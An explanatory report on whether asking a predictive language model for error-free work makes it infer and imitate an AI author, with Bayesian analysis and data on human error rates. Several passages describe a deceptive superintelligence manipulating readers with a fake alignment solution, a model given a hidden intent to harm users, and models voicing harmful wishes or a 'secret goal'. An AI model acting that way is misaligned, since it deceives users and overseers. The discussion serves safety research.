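# Flawless text as evidence of an AI author: what asking a predictive model for error-free work implies

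## What is a predictive model, and why does its guess about the author matter?

A predictive model, or predictor, is trained to estimate what text is likely to come next, given the text so far. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as predictors. People mostly want them to produce work, such as a proof, a legal summary or a working program. A predictor does this by continuing a document as its likely author would, so the quality and character of the result depend on who that likely author is. Human experts make mistakes and polish some parts of their work more than others, so a request for error-free work might suggest an AI author rather than a human one. Some AI safety researchers regard that as unsafe, because the AI that the predictor imitates could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

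To train a predictive model, developers collect a huge quantity of text, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have a neural network assign a probability to every possible next token at each point. They then adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers call this stage pre-training, and a base model is one that has had no other training. To write something new, the network draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

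*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Claude's maker Anthropic, points out how much predicting text demands of a model. If a document opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution, only a model that can multiply will reliably arrive at 9,716. In a harder example from the post, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows, and of what the story's author is doing with them.

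Small habits matter too, because every token counts towards the training score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a predictor may spend capacity on predicting people's synonyms, formatting and grammar, which could be a nuisance when its users care about harder things. This matters for the question of flawless text because it means that training rewards a predictor for tracking how careful a writer is.

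Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human chess games, written as strings of moves. The models' only task was to predict the next character, and nobody gave them the rules. To test whether the models' internal activations held information about player skill, Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier, on those activations to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, against 69.3% on a network of the same design with random weights. The model had learned to estimate how good the players were, because that helps to predict their moves.

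The estimate also affected play. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model won 16.7% of them against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. When Karvonen pushed the model's activations in the "high skill" direction, its win rate rose to 43.2%. One explanation Karvonen offers is that a game full of random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicted weak play. In games without the random opening, the same push helped only slightly (69.6% to 72.3%), while pushing in the opposite direction cut the win rate to 11.9%.

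### Conditioning and the inferred author

Conditioning means giving a predictor some text or observation and asking what is likely, given that it is there. Typing a prompt is the everyday case. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ a possible continuation and $a$ a possible author, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid a, x).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of each author given the text so far, and the second is the probability that this author would continue with $y$. The formula describes how a good predictor's probabilities are related, but the network doesn't have to compute anything like this sum. The inferred author is the kind of writer that a predictor's output implies it is imitating, whether or not it could identify that writer.

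Some evidence supports that last qualification. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a base model and its post-trained counterpart, which had been trained further to act as an assistant. The post-trained model answered everyday moral dilemmas under a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wished to harm the user but should behave helpfully because it had no opportunity to cause harm. Amram removed any suspicious answers, then used the base model to score how probable each remaining answer was after an introduction describing a secretly harmful assistant and after one describing an ordinary assistant. The difference, summed over 30 answers, separated the harmful assistant's answers from ordinary ones with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Amram asked the post-trained model directly which instruction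 lay behind the answers it had written, it scored 0.36. The models were small, and the hidden character came from a prompt rather than from training, so the result may not carry over to larger systems. Still, it shows that a predictor's probabilities can carry information about the character behind a text that a closely related assistant does not report.

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the view from a camera. The data show whatever the collection procedure recorded, and a user can condition only on what the camera could show, not on the facts behind it. For example, putting "New York Times" at the top of a page does not make it a *New York Times* article, so the prediction depends on where pages with that heading tend to come from. Later events can also be evidence about earlier ones. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very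 probably there today.

One of their demonstrations used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), it wrote that there was no single solution. That is a fair guess at how a real document with that title would continue. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is a group that researches the problem), the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The added words changed what sort of document this was likely to be, but didn't give the model a solution.

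"Author" here is shorthand for a writer and their surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a strong predictor models a single writer in isolation, since what people write depends on their surroundings. An error-free page might come from a careful writer, a careless one with a good proofreader, or someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer, and a good predictor would have to spread its probability over all of these.

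### Predicting people, and the danger of predicting an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* looks for a safe way to use powerful predictors when nobody can reliably tell what such a model has worked out internally. It proposes having them predict the most useful work that *humans* would produce. A user who wants research on some problem would condition the model on a situation in which capable people had done that research, then read the predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues expect text by humans, even rare and unusual humans, to be fairly safe, but they don't expect the same of text by AI systems.

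The approach could go beyond copying particular people. A predictor might continue a document by a researcher who is always well rested, or by a team larger than any that exists. The ceiling, which they call "max human", is roughly what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, say five years. They hope that work below that ceiling would be enough to help make the next, stronger systems safe.

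A user cannot simply stipulate a human author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a model on "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990 such a game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from an AI. They expect the problem to get worse for two reasons. AI will produce more of the text online, so any given document will be more likely to come from AI. AI systems will also improve, so a particularly good piece of work will be stronger evidence of an AI author.

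An AI author is not necessarily dangerous, so the argument needs a second step to show why one might be. The 2023 paper provides it with an extreme case, in which the model is conditioned on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. People are very unlikely to produce one that quickly, so explanations that would normally deserve almost no weight have to be considered. One is that a deceptive superintelligent AI published the "solution" to manipulate its readers.

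As an invented example, suppose a predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI already existing, and the AI, if it exists, would certainly produce the document. Suppose also that the probability of people producing it by ordinary means is 1 in 1,000,000. The AI is then about 100 times likelier to be the source. But if the AI would produce that document only one time in a thousand, a human source is about ten times likelier. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the threshold moves in this way. They also argue that the predictor can be dangerous without being superintelligent or having seen any text by a malign AI, because nobody should follow the advice of a human researcher doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

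A tidy quarterly report is much more probable than a sudden solution to alignment, and if an AI wrote it, that AI was most likely a commercial chatbot. So a request for a flawless report could easily shift the inferred author from a person to an AI without making a scheming superintelligence at all likely. Anyone who thinks such a request is dangerous has to argue separately that the AI is likely to be a scheming superintelligence. The 2023 paper considers several remedies, including asking for less and conditioning on worlds where advanced AI is unlikely.

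### The human boundary

The chess example illustrates what this report calls the human boundary, which is the limit beyond which a predictor rates an AI as a more likely author of a text than any person or group of people.

This boundary is different from the limit of human ability, which is what "max human" describes, because it depends on who usually produces such things as well as on who could. Between 1990 and 2022, the best human players remained strong at chess, but programs became stronger than them, so the same description came to fit a different kind of player. The boundary can therefore be well below the limit of human ability, and it can move while human ability stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can push the safe region up towards the human maximum, but a short prompt from an ordinary user includes very little such conditioning.

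The main question is whether asking for no mistakes goes beyond human ability even when the task itself does not. An accountant can prepare a tax return, but fewer accountants could prepare two hundred without one wrong figure or misspelt name, even though no single return is beyond human skill.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss output quality in general ("a particularly good output"), and the point about errors is an application of their argument. The argument does not obviously extend to errors. A superhuman chess game contains moves that no person would have found, whereas a person could have written everything in an error-free letter, so the only evidence is the absence of errors. "No mistakes" is also ambiguous. Surface errors are slips of spelling, grammar, punctuation and formatting, while substantive errors are mistakes of fact, logic, calculation or code. A text is flawless in either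 respect if a competent checker would find no errors of that kind. Spelling checkers have made text without typos easy for everyone to produce, so such a page may be weak evidence about its author, while a long calculation without a slip is stronger evidence.

### From predictors to assistants

Almost nobody uses a base model directly, so the argument matters in practice only if it still holds after post-training. A common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible, but uncertain, that a model trained this way is still a predictor, one that behaves as though it were permanently conditioned on some description of a good answer. They feared that it might instead be an agent with aims of its own, in which case careful conditioning would offer no protection.

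The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the current account of how predictive models become assistants. A persona is a character that a language model can simulate: a real person, a fictional one, or an AI system. *The persona selection model* proposes that pre-training teaches a model a probability distribution over personas, and that post-training updates this distribution. Each post-training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant must be to give that answer to that input. This would explain why models that learn to insert security holes into code, unasked, can go on to express a wish to harm people, because the examples are evidence of a malicious character as well as a bad programmer. Since post-training leaves a distribution rather than one fixed character, the wording of a request can still shift which version of the Assistant answers. The argument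 about flawless text applies to chatbots only if wording has this effect.

However, one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so a request for perfect work cannot simply shift its guess about the author of a chatbot's answer from "person" to "AI". The request might instead change the mix of characters the model draws on. Marks and colleagues describe an Assistant that draws so heavily on human characters that Claude, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors". It also draws on fictional machines. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its "secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this is not evidence that the model had one. It does suggest where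 a model may turn when the context calls for a sinister AI, which lends a little support to the second step of the 2023 argument.

Other evidence supports the idea that assistants inherit their characters from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits form early in pre-training, and that adding them to the finished assistant still brings out the same traits. A LessWrong commenter on *The persona selection model* found the evidence from training on insecure code less convincing. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs, the commenter argued, so supporters could also have counted it as a success if the models had stayed harmless; surprising predictions made in advance would be better evidence. Marks replied that the code looked too egregious to be accidental. Amram's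 experiment partly meets the commenter's standard, since it was designed to test a consequence of the theory, that base models should already hold the information behind an assistant's hidden character.

Marks and colleagues say they are "overall unsure" how complete their account is, and they report results that a pure predictor should not produce. In one, a user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide whether it does a harmless sum about dice or writes a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. A model predicting the next word should treat heads and tails about equally, and the base model typically did. The post-trained model gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the dice and 1% to the other. Post-training had affected how the model predicted the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

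Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, suggests that longer and more intensive post-training may make models less like any persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account had become a worse guide, though they find it plausible that it will. An argument that starts from the inferred author is strongest for base models, and as post-training increases, there is more reason to check it against the behaviour of the assistants people use.

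## How can an absence of errors be evidence of an AI author?

An absence of errors is evidence of an AI author if AI systems write error-free texts more often than people do. The strength of this evidence depends on two numbers. The base rate is the share of texts of a given kind that AI wrote. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a feature is in AI-written text than in human-written text.

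Bayes' rule combines them. Let $A$ mean that an AI wrote the text, $H$ that a person did, and $F$ that a checker found no errors in it. Let $\pi$ be the base rate. Then $P(A \mid F) = \pi\,P(F \mid A)/P(F)$ and $P(H \mid F) = (1-\pi)\,P(F \mid H)/P(F)$. Dividing the first by the second gets rid of $P(F)$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(H \mid F)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(F \mid H)}.$$

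When a check finds no errors, the odds of an AI author equal the odds before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that result. (Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%.) Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect predictors to infer AI authors more often. More AI text online raises the base rate, and so the odds before the check, while better AI raises the likelihood ratio of good work. A predictor uses the base rate and likelihood ratio it learned from its training data, whether or not they are accurate.

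Statisticians have long used this method to study disputed authorship. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, applied it to the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym. They counted common words such as articles and prepositions, which each man used at his own steady rate, and concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. Counting errors works the same way, and an error-free text has a count of zero.

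Chess is a closer parallel, because a suspiciously strong game is one with too few mistakes. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan (2022) considers a performance so good that an honest player of that rating would match it about once in 30,000 tries. Regan roughly estimates that perhaps one player in 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 100 online. Given that performance, the odds that the player cheated are only about 3 to 1 in person, but 300 to 1 online. These odds don't account for how many other players one could have tested.

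Flawless text can raise the odds of an AI author, but never to certainty. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a probability of exactly 1 would require text that no person could write, and "unusually polished" text falls far short of that.

### Why length matters

Suppose a writer makes $e$ errors per word and that errors fall independently. Each word is clean with probability $1-e$, so $n$ words are all clean with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is about $\exp(-en)$ when $e$ is small. With $e_H$ for people and $e_A$ for AI, the likelihood ratio of a clean text is

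$$\frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(F \mid H)} \approx \exp\big((e_H - e_A)\,n\big).$$

This example uses invented numbers. People make one surface error per 2,000 words, AI makes one per 50,000, and AI wrote a quarter of the texts, so the starting odds of an AI author are 1 to 3. At 500 words, 78% of human texts and 99% of AI texts are error-free. The likelihood ratio is only 1.27, so an error-free text raises the probability of an AI author from 25% to about 30%. At 10,000 words, 82% of AI texts are error-free, compared with fewer than 1% of human texts. The ratio is about 120, which raises the probability to about 98%.

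In this example, an AI becomes the more likely author of a clean text at about 2,300 words. That threshold depends much more on the human error rate than on the AI's. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the ratio at 10,000 words would rise only from about 120 to about 145, because most AI texts of that length were already clean.

In the same example, one error in 10,000 words lowers the probability of an AI author from 98% to 62%, and a second lowers it to 6%.

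Length also limited Mosteller and Wallace's analysis. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, note that the evidence was weaker for two essays containing few of the telltale words, and for a jointly written one that was probably too short. But short texts can contain plenty of evidence besides their errors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on documents averaging 751 words. It recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. At that length, the invented error rates would give a ratio of about 1.4. So if a short text already reads like the work of an AI or a person, removing its typos should do little to change the verdict.

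### The limit set by careful people

The example assumed that everyone is equally careless. Now let one fifth of human texts be so well proofread that they contain one surface error in 100,000 words, while the other four fifths stay as they were. At 10,000 words, the chance that a human text is clean becomes

$$0.8\,e^{-5} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1} \approx 0.186,$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The likelihood ratio falls from about 120 to 4.4, and the probability of an AI author falls from 98% to about 59%.

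Let $q$ be the share of human texts, of the relevant kind and length, that are flawless. In general, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed $1/q$, because its numerator, $P(F \mid A)$, is at most 1 and its denominator is $q$. In the example, $1/q$ is about 5.4, so a flawless text could raise the probability of an AI author only to 64%, even if the AI never made a surface error. The evidence is limited whenever enough human texts are clean, even if most people are careless.

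An AI is the more likely author of a clean text only if $q$, the share of human texts that are clean, is smaller than the starting odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Fewer than one in three human texts would have to be clean if the base rate of AI authorship is 25%, and fewer than one in 19 if it is 5%.

Longer texts do not necessarily help, as the same invented numbers show:

| Length in words | AI texts that are clean | Probability of AI if all people are alike | Probability of AI if one fifth of human texts are well proofread |
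|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 30% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 47% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 98% | 59% |
| 50,000 | 37% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 2% | over 99.9% | 18% |

The last column peaks at just under 60%, near 10,700 words, and then falls. The well-proofread texts have half the AI's error rate, so an error-free book of 200,000 words is more likely to be one of them than to be the AI's. If they had the same error rate as the AI, the likelihood ratio would level off at five as texts got longer.

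The pages of a real book share an author, and often a proofreader, so the thousandth clean page adds little to what the first few hundred showed. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the best possible test separates human from machine text exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, provided the two differ at all. But the proof assumes that the samples, unlike a book's pages, are independent draws from one human source or one machine source. Schnell claims more cautiously that extra text cannot make the best classifier worse, though extra text alone does not guarantee that the classifier's error shrinks to zero.

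Some of the careful human texts will be clean because an AI corrected them. Schnell lists several mixed cases, such as a writer who drafts an essay alone and then asks an AI to correct the grammar. Counting that essay as human raises $q$ and weakens the evidence, while counting it as AI raises the base rate instead. For the safety argument, it seems better to count it as human, since the person still decided what the essay would say.

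### Errors that cluster and errors that nobody finds

The formula $\exp(-en)$ assumes that errors occur independently. Regan uses flooding to show why this matters. If 100 houses stand far apart, they are extremely unlikely to all flood at once, but one big storm could flood them all if they stood together. The moves in a chess game are not fully independent, so Regan lowers the chess scores by 10–15%.

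Errors in writing also cluster. Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, had two trained annotators correct text from ordinary websites. The test portion had 1,679 corrections across 3,981 sentences. If these had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about a third of the sentences, but only about a quarter contained errors. Differences in sentence length probably explain some of the gap.

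Error rates also vary between texts, and this matters more here. The usual model for such variation is the negative binomial distribution, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes as a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) whose rate is itself random. It gives more zeros than a Poisson distribution with the same average. In the simple example, 10,000 words of human text contain five errors on average. If the rate varies widely from text to text, following an exponential distribution, one human text in six is clean instead of one in about 150, and the probability of an AI author falls from 98% to 62%, even without a separate class of expert proofreaders.

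Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than an actual absence of errors, because a checker can miss some. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) models each reading as having only some probability of catching each remaining misprint. If a checker catches half the errors in both kinds of text, 10,000 words give only as much evidence as 5,000 perfectly checked ones, and the 98% falls to 79%.

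Some errors are much harder to catch than others. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, observes that "adn" is easier to spot than a slip in a long German journal title, and that wrong cross-references between equations are harder to spot than most typos. A calculation that ignores these differences underestimates the number of errors left over. In one of Tierney's cases, where readers catch 90% of errors on average, four readings leave 22 times as many errors as that calculation predicts.

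*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with a way to estimate how many errors two proofreaders have missed. If one finds $a$ errors, the other finds $b$, and $c$ are on both lists, the total is about $ab/c$. If they find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common, the total is about 36. They have found 34 different errors, so about two remain. But if neither finds any, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so a clean result has to be judged by how well the proofreaders did on other texts.

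A predictor can use an absence of errors to infer the author only if it can check the work itself. Karvonen's chess model could estimate skill because it had learned to tell strong moves from weak ones. A predictor that cannot follow a calculation cannot use the calculation's correctness as evidence, though neat formatting and confident prose may still affect its predictions.

### Surface and substantive errors

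The absence of surface errors and the absence of substantive errors need separate likelihood ratios, because a text can have few errors of one kind and still contain the other. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) draws on published corrections to news articles, which are proofread well enough to contain few grammatical errors but still get facts wrong.

For surface errors, the limit $1/q$ is often low. If 80% of human business letters have no surface errors (another invented figure), a clean letter multiplies the odds of an AI author by at most 1.25. Checking facts, calculations and code takes more work than proofreading, so $q$ may be far smaller for substantive errors in a long text. If only 2% of human engineering reports of a certain length had no substantive errors, the limit would be 50.

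The ratio comes near that limit only if the AI gets the substance right. If 30% of AI reports were free of substantive errors, the ratio would be 15. If only 1% were, it would be one half, and a report with no substantive errors would be evidence of a *human* author. AI systems also make characteristic mistakes. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects signs of AI writing from the labels used by Wikipedia editors, and these include errors such as broken templates and invented references. A reference to a book that doesn't exist is strong evidence of AI, even in an article with perfect grammar.

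*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that people and detectors commonly cite grammar and fluency when judging whether a human or a machine wrote a text, but that these features can support either verdict.

For a text with neither kind of error, multiplying the two ratios is valid only if surface and substantive errors are independent for a given kind of author, and they probably aren't. A publisher that pays a proofreader is more likely to pay a fact-checker too, so a human text free of one kind of error is more likely to be free of the other. Multiplying the ratios would therefore exaggerate the evidence for AI.

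### Why genre matters more than the overall average

Both the base rate and $q$ depend on the kind of text. Flachs and colleagues found about 147 errors per 10,000 tokens on websites with restricted addresses such as .gov and .edu, and 1,676 in one set of sentences by learners of English, so an average of the two rates would not describe either kind of text.

The gap in errors between human and AI texts also varies. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) ran a grammar checker over human and AI texts from three collections. In the first, where much of the human writing was fiction, it flagged an average of 14.1 problems per human text and 6.4 per AI text. In the other two, the averages were 5.3 against 4.5 and 5.8 against 4.4. But the human texts were longer, and the rates per 1,000 words were about 20 against 11 in the first collection, 21 against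 19 in the second, and 9.8 against 9.2 in the third.

If those flags were all real errors and occurred independently, a clean 500-word text would have a likelihood ratio of about 94 in the first collection, 2.4 in the second and 1.4 in the third. With a base rate of 25%, the probability of an AI author would be 97%, 44% or 31%, depending only on the collection. The 97% figure is the least reliable because a grammar checker may well flag literary or old-fashioned prose that contains no mistakes. Many of the AI texts also came from models of GPT-4o's generation or earlier, and current models may make fewer errors.

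Detectors trained on one kind of text have the same difficulty. One classifier that Pudasaini and colleagues trained on the first collection scored 97 out of 100 there and 67 on the second. Schnell cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Learners' essays usually contain many errors, but those detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, so the errors did little to prevent false flags.

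Regan's method avoids this problem in chess by comparing players with others of the same rating, so a grandmaster is not suspected merely for playing better than a club member. A predictor asked for a "flawless" document would need a similar comparison. If the text so far looks like a published court judgment, the comparison should be with judges who have clerks and editors. Suppose 60% of their judgments have no surface errors. If the initial probability of an AI author is 25%, the absence of surface errors can raise it to at most 36%. If only 2% of human forum posts of the same length have no surface errors, the probability can rise from 25% to as much as 94%.

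## How often is human expert work free of errors?

How strongly a flawless text suggests an AI author depends on $q$, the share of comparable human texts that are also flawless. Few long human-written documents seem to be free of substantive errors, but the measured share depends heavily on what the checkers counted as an error and how hard they looked.

### Newspapers and encyclopedias

People who appear in a news story are well placed to spot its mistakes. For *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources, and they found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. Some complained about emphasis or missing context, which a reporter might dispute, but few could check the parts of a story that did not concern them.

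In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier found that newspapers ran corrections for fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors. Printed corrections therefore show what kinds of mistakes get past editors, but not how many.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, researchers at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, classified 234 corrections that its papers printed between 2020 and 2023. Wrong words accounted for 121 of them (57 were names of people, places, organisations and the like), wrong numbers for 79 and wrong phrases for 30. Only four were grammatical, such as "11th 1st" for "November 1st". Copy-editing probably explains part of that low figure, but newspapers also rarely print corrections for small mistakes such as a missing comma.

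Some of the mistakes were kinds that AI seems to make rarely. In 49 corrections, the writer had used the Japanese characters for a different word that sounds the same, given a number with too many or too few digits, or used the wrong unit or period, such as barrels for gallons. The researchers found only one such mistake among 620 false answers from language models. The comparison is rough because 375 of those answers came from a collection of deliberately induced errors.

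A predictor may not detect any of the errors in such an article. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, 147 of the real errors in context. It scored 16.9 out of 100 at identifying the wrong words, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Since a predictor can use only the errors it detects, it may greatly overestimate how often news articles are flawless.

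Encyclopedias are checked more thoroughly than news, but they also contain errors. For *Internet Encyclopaedias Go Head to Head* (2005), the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science entries without telling them which encyclopedia each came from. They found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, about three per entry. Only eight were serious, four in each encyclopedia. Britannica disputed many of the criticisms.

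### Peer-reviewed papers

A program can find one kind of error in psychology papers by calculation alone. Papers report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect), and the first two determine the third. In *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, Nuijten and colleagues (2016) recalculated more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed the statistical conclusion. This check does not detect other kinds of error.

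In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of mistakes. They used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers about AI from two conferences and a journal, telling it to ignore writing quality and report only objective mistakes, such as faulty derivations, miscalculations and references to the wrong table. The model then made a second pass to remove doubtful findings. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader turned up in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the conference or journal.

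To test the checker, the researchers reviewed 316 of its findings by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. These figures allow a rough estimate of $q$. Nineteen papers had nothing flagged. If about a sixth of flags are false and they fall at random, slightly under half of truly clean papers would have no flags. That suggests at most about 40 papers were clean, or fewer than 2%. Mistakes the checker missed would lower the figure further.

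One reason to doubt this estimate is that the number of flags varied between papers only about as much as it would by chance if every paper had the same underlying rate. Some research groups are surely more careful than others, so more variation would be expected. Perhaps few groups are careful enough to stand out, but a model told to look for mistakes may also report four or five in almost any paper, including error-free ones. The hand check doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covered only papers in which the model had already reported something serious.

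AI-assisted writing cannot explain most of these mistakes. Papers from one of the conferences averaged 4.1 flags in 2018, well before chatbots were in common use, and papers from the other averaged 3.8 in 2021.

All 2,500 papers had passed peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found fewer than three on average. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and important, and they rarely redo its calculations.

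AI systems can now do some of the checking that referees skip. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Weaker models did much worse in Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, where two older open models caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper.

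Authors who run several good systems before publishing could therefore remove many more mistakes than referees do, which could raise $q$. Bianchi and colleagues saw no sign of this up to 2025. Flags per paper had instead increased to 5.2 at the first conference and 5.9 at the second.

### Published mathematics

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used a machine to search more than 65,000 mathematics papers for errors, and reported them in 3.6% of papers in geometric topology and 13.6% in history and overview, with other fields in between. These rates are far below those for AI papers, but the gap doesn't show that mathematicians are much more careful, because the count for AI papers included wrong cross-references and typos in formulas.

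A stricter test is to formalise the mathematics, which means rewriting it in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Lean is the best-known system for this, and Mathlib is its main library of checked mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems, but not the proofs, of 50 papers from one of the field's most selective journals. Seven of the theorems were false as printed because an assumption was missing. In one, a positive number had to be at most some multiple of $\log \ell$, but the paper did not say that $\ell$ must be at least 2. When $\ell = 1$, the logarithm is zero, so the inequality fails.

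Nearly all these slips were trivial, and any specialist would have guessed the missing assumption. Still, authors and referees read the main theorem more carefully than any other sentence. The formalisers did no better. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, even though the formalisers had reviewed every one by hand.

| Human work | What checkers looked for | Share in which they found none |
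|---|---|---|
| Local news and feature stories (Maier) | any inaccuracy a source noticed | 39% |
| Psychology papers (Nuijten and colleagues) | inconsistent p-values | about 50% |
| AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | any objective mistake | 0.8% |
| Mathematics papers (Rivin) | mathematical errors | 86–96%, by field |
| Theorems as printed (Browning and colleagues) | missing assumptions | 86% |
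| Formal versions of those theorems, after human review (Browning and colleagues) | mistranslations | 78% |

The high percentages in the table come from short texts or narrow checks. A theorem is a few lines long, while the paper containing it may run to a hundred pages.

Errors can survive for years in papers that experts admire. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, Fukui (2026) recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky found a mistake in a key lemma of one of his own important papers long after publication. Nobody had noticed it because few people check the hard technical arguments of an author they trust. Refereeing can work very well when enough depends on it, but few papers get as much attention as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Referees found a gap in that proof in 1993, and it took a year to repair.

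### What a proof checker certifies

A small amount of human work is close to flawless. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" of it but could not check all the computations. Hales began a project called Flyspeck to formalise the whole proof, and a team finished it in 2014, after eleven years. According to Fukui, this was the first time a machine had certified a proof that referees could not.

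CompCert is a comparable case in software. It is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into processor instructions, and Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that its translation preserves what the original code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations by the then-current version of CompCert.

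They had found faults in earlier versions of CompCert, outside what the proof covered. Some were in parts that Leroy's team had not verified. Another came from the processor description that the proof relied on, which left out a limit on the size of a certain number. As a result, CompCert could produce an instruction that the real processor had no room to store.

Mathematical proofs have the same weak point. A checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to check that it is the statement they meant. Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, once depended on the value Lean gave the function at a point where it is undefined. Nobody had chosen that value, and according to Fukui, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason if the value had been zero. It was about −0.98,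 and the current version excludes the point.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an error in the formal version of Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found an easy proof of it.

The certificate doesn't cover the prose accompanying a formal proof either. In the project behind *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted an argument and Aristotle formalised it. The researchers then noticed a gap in the draft, which puzzled them because the formal proof was already complete. They translated the formal proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

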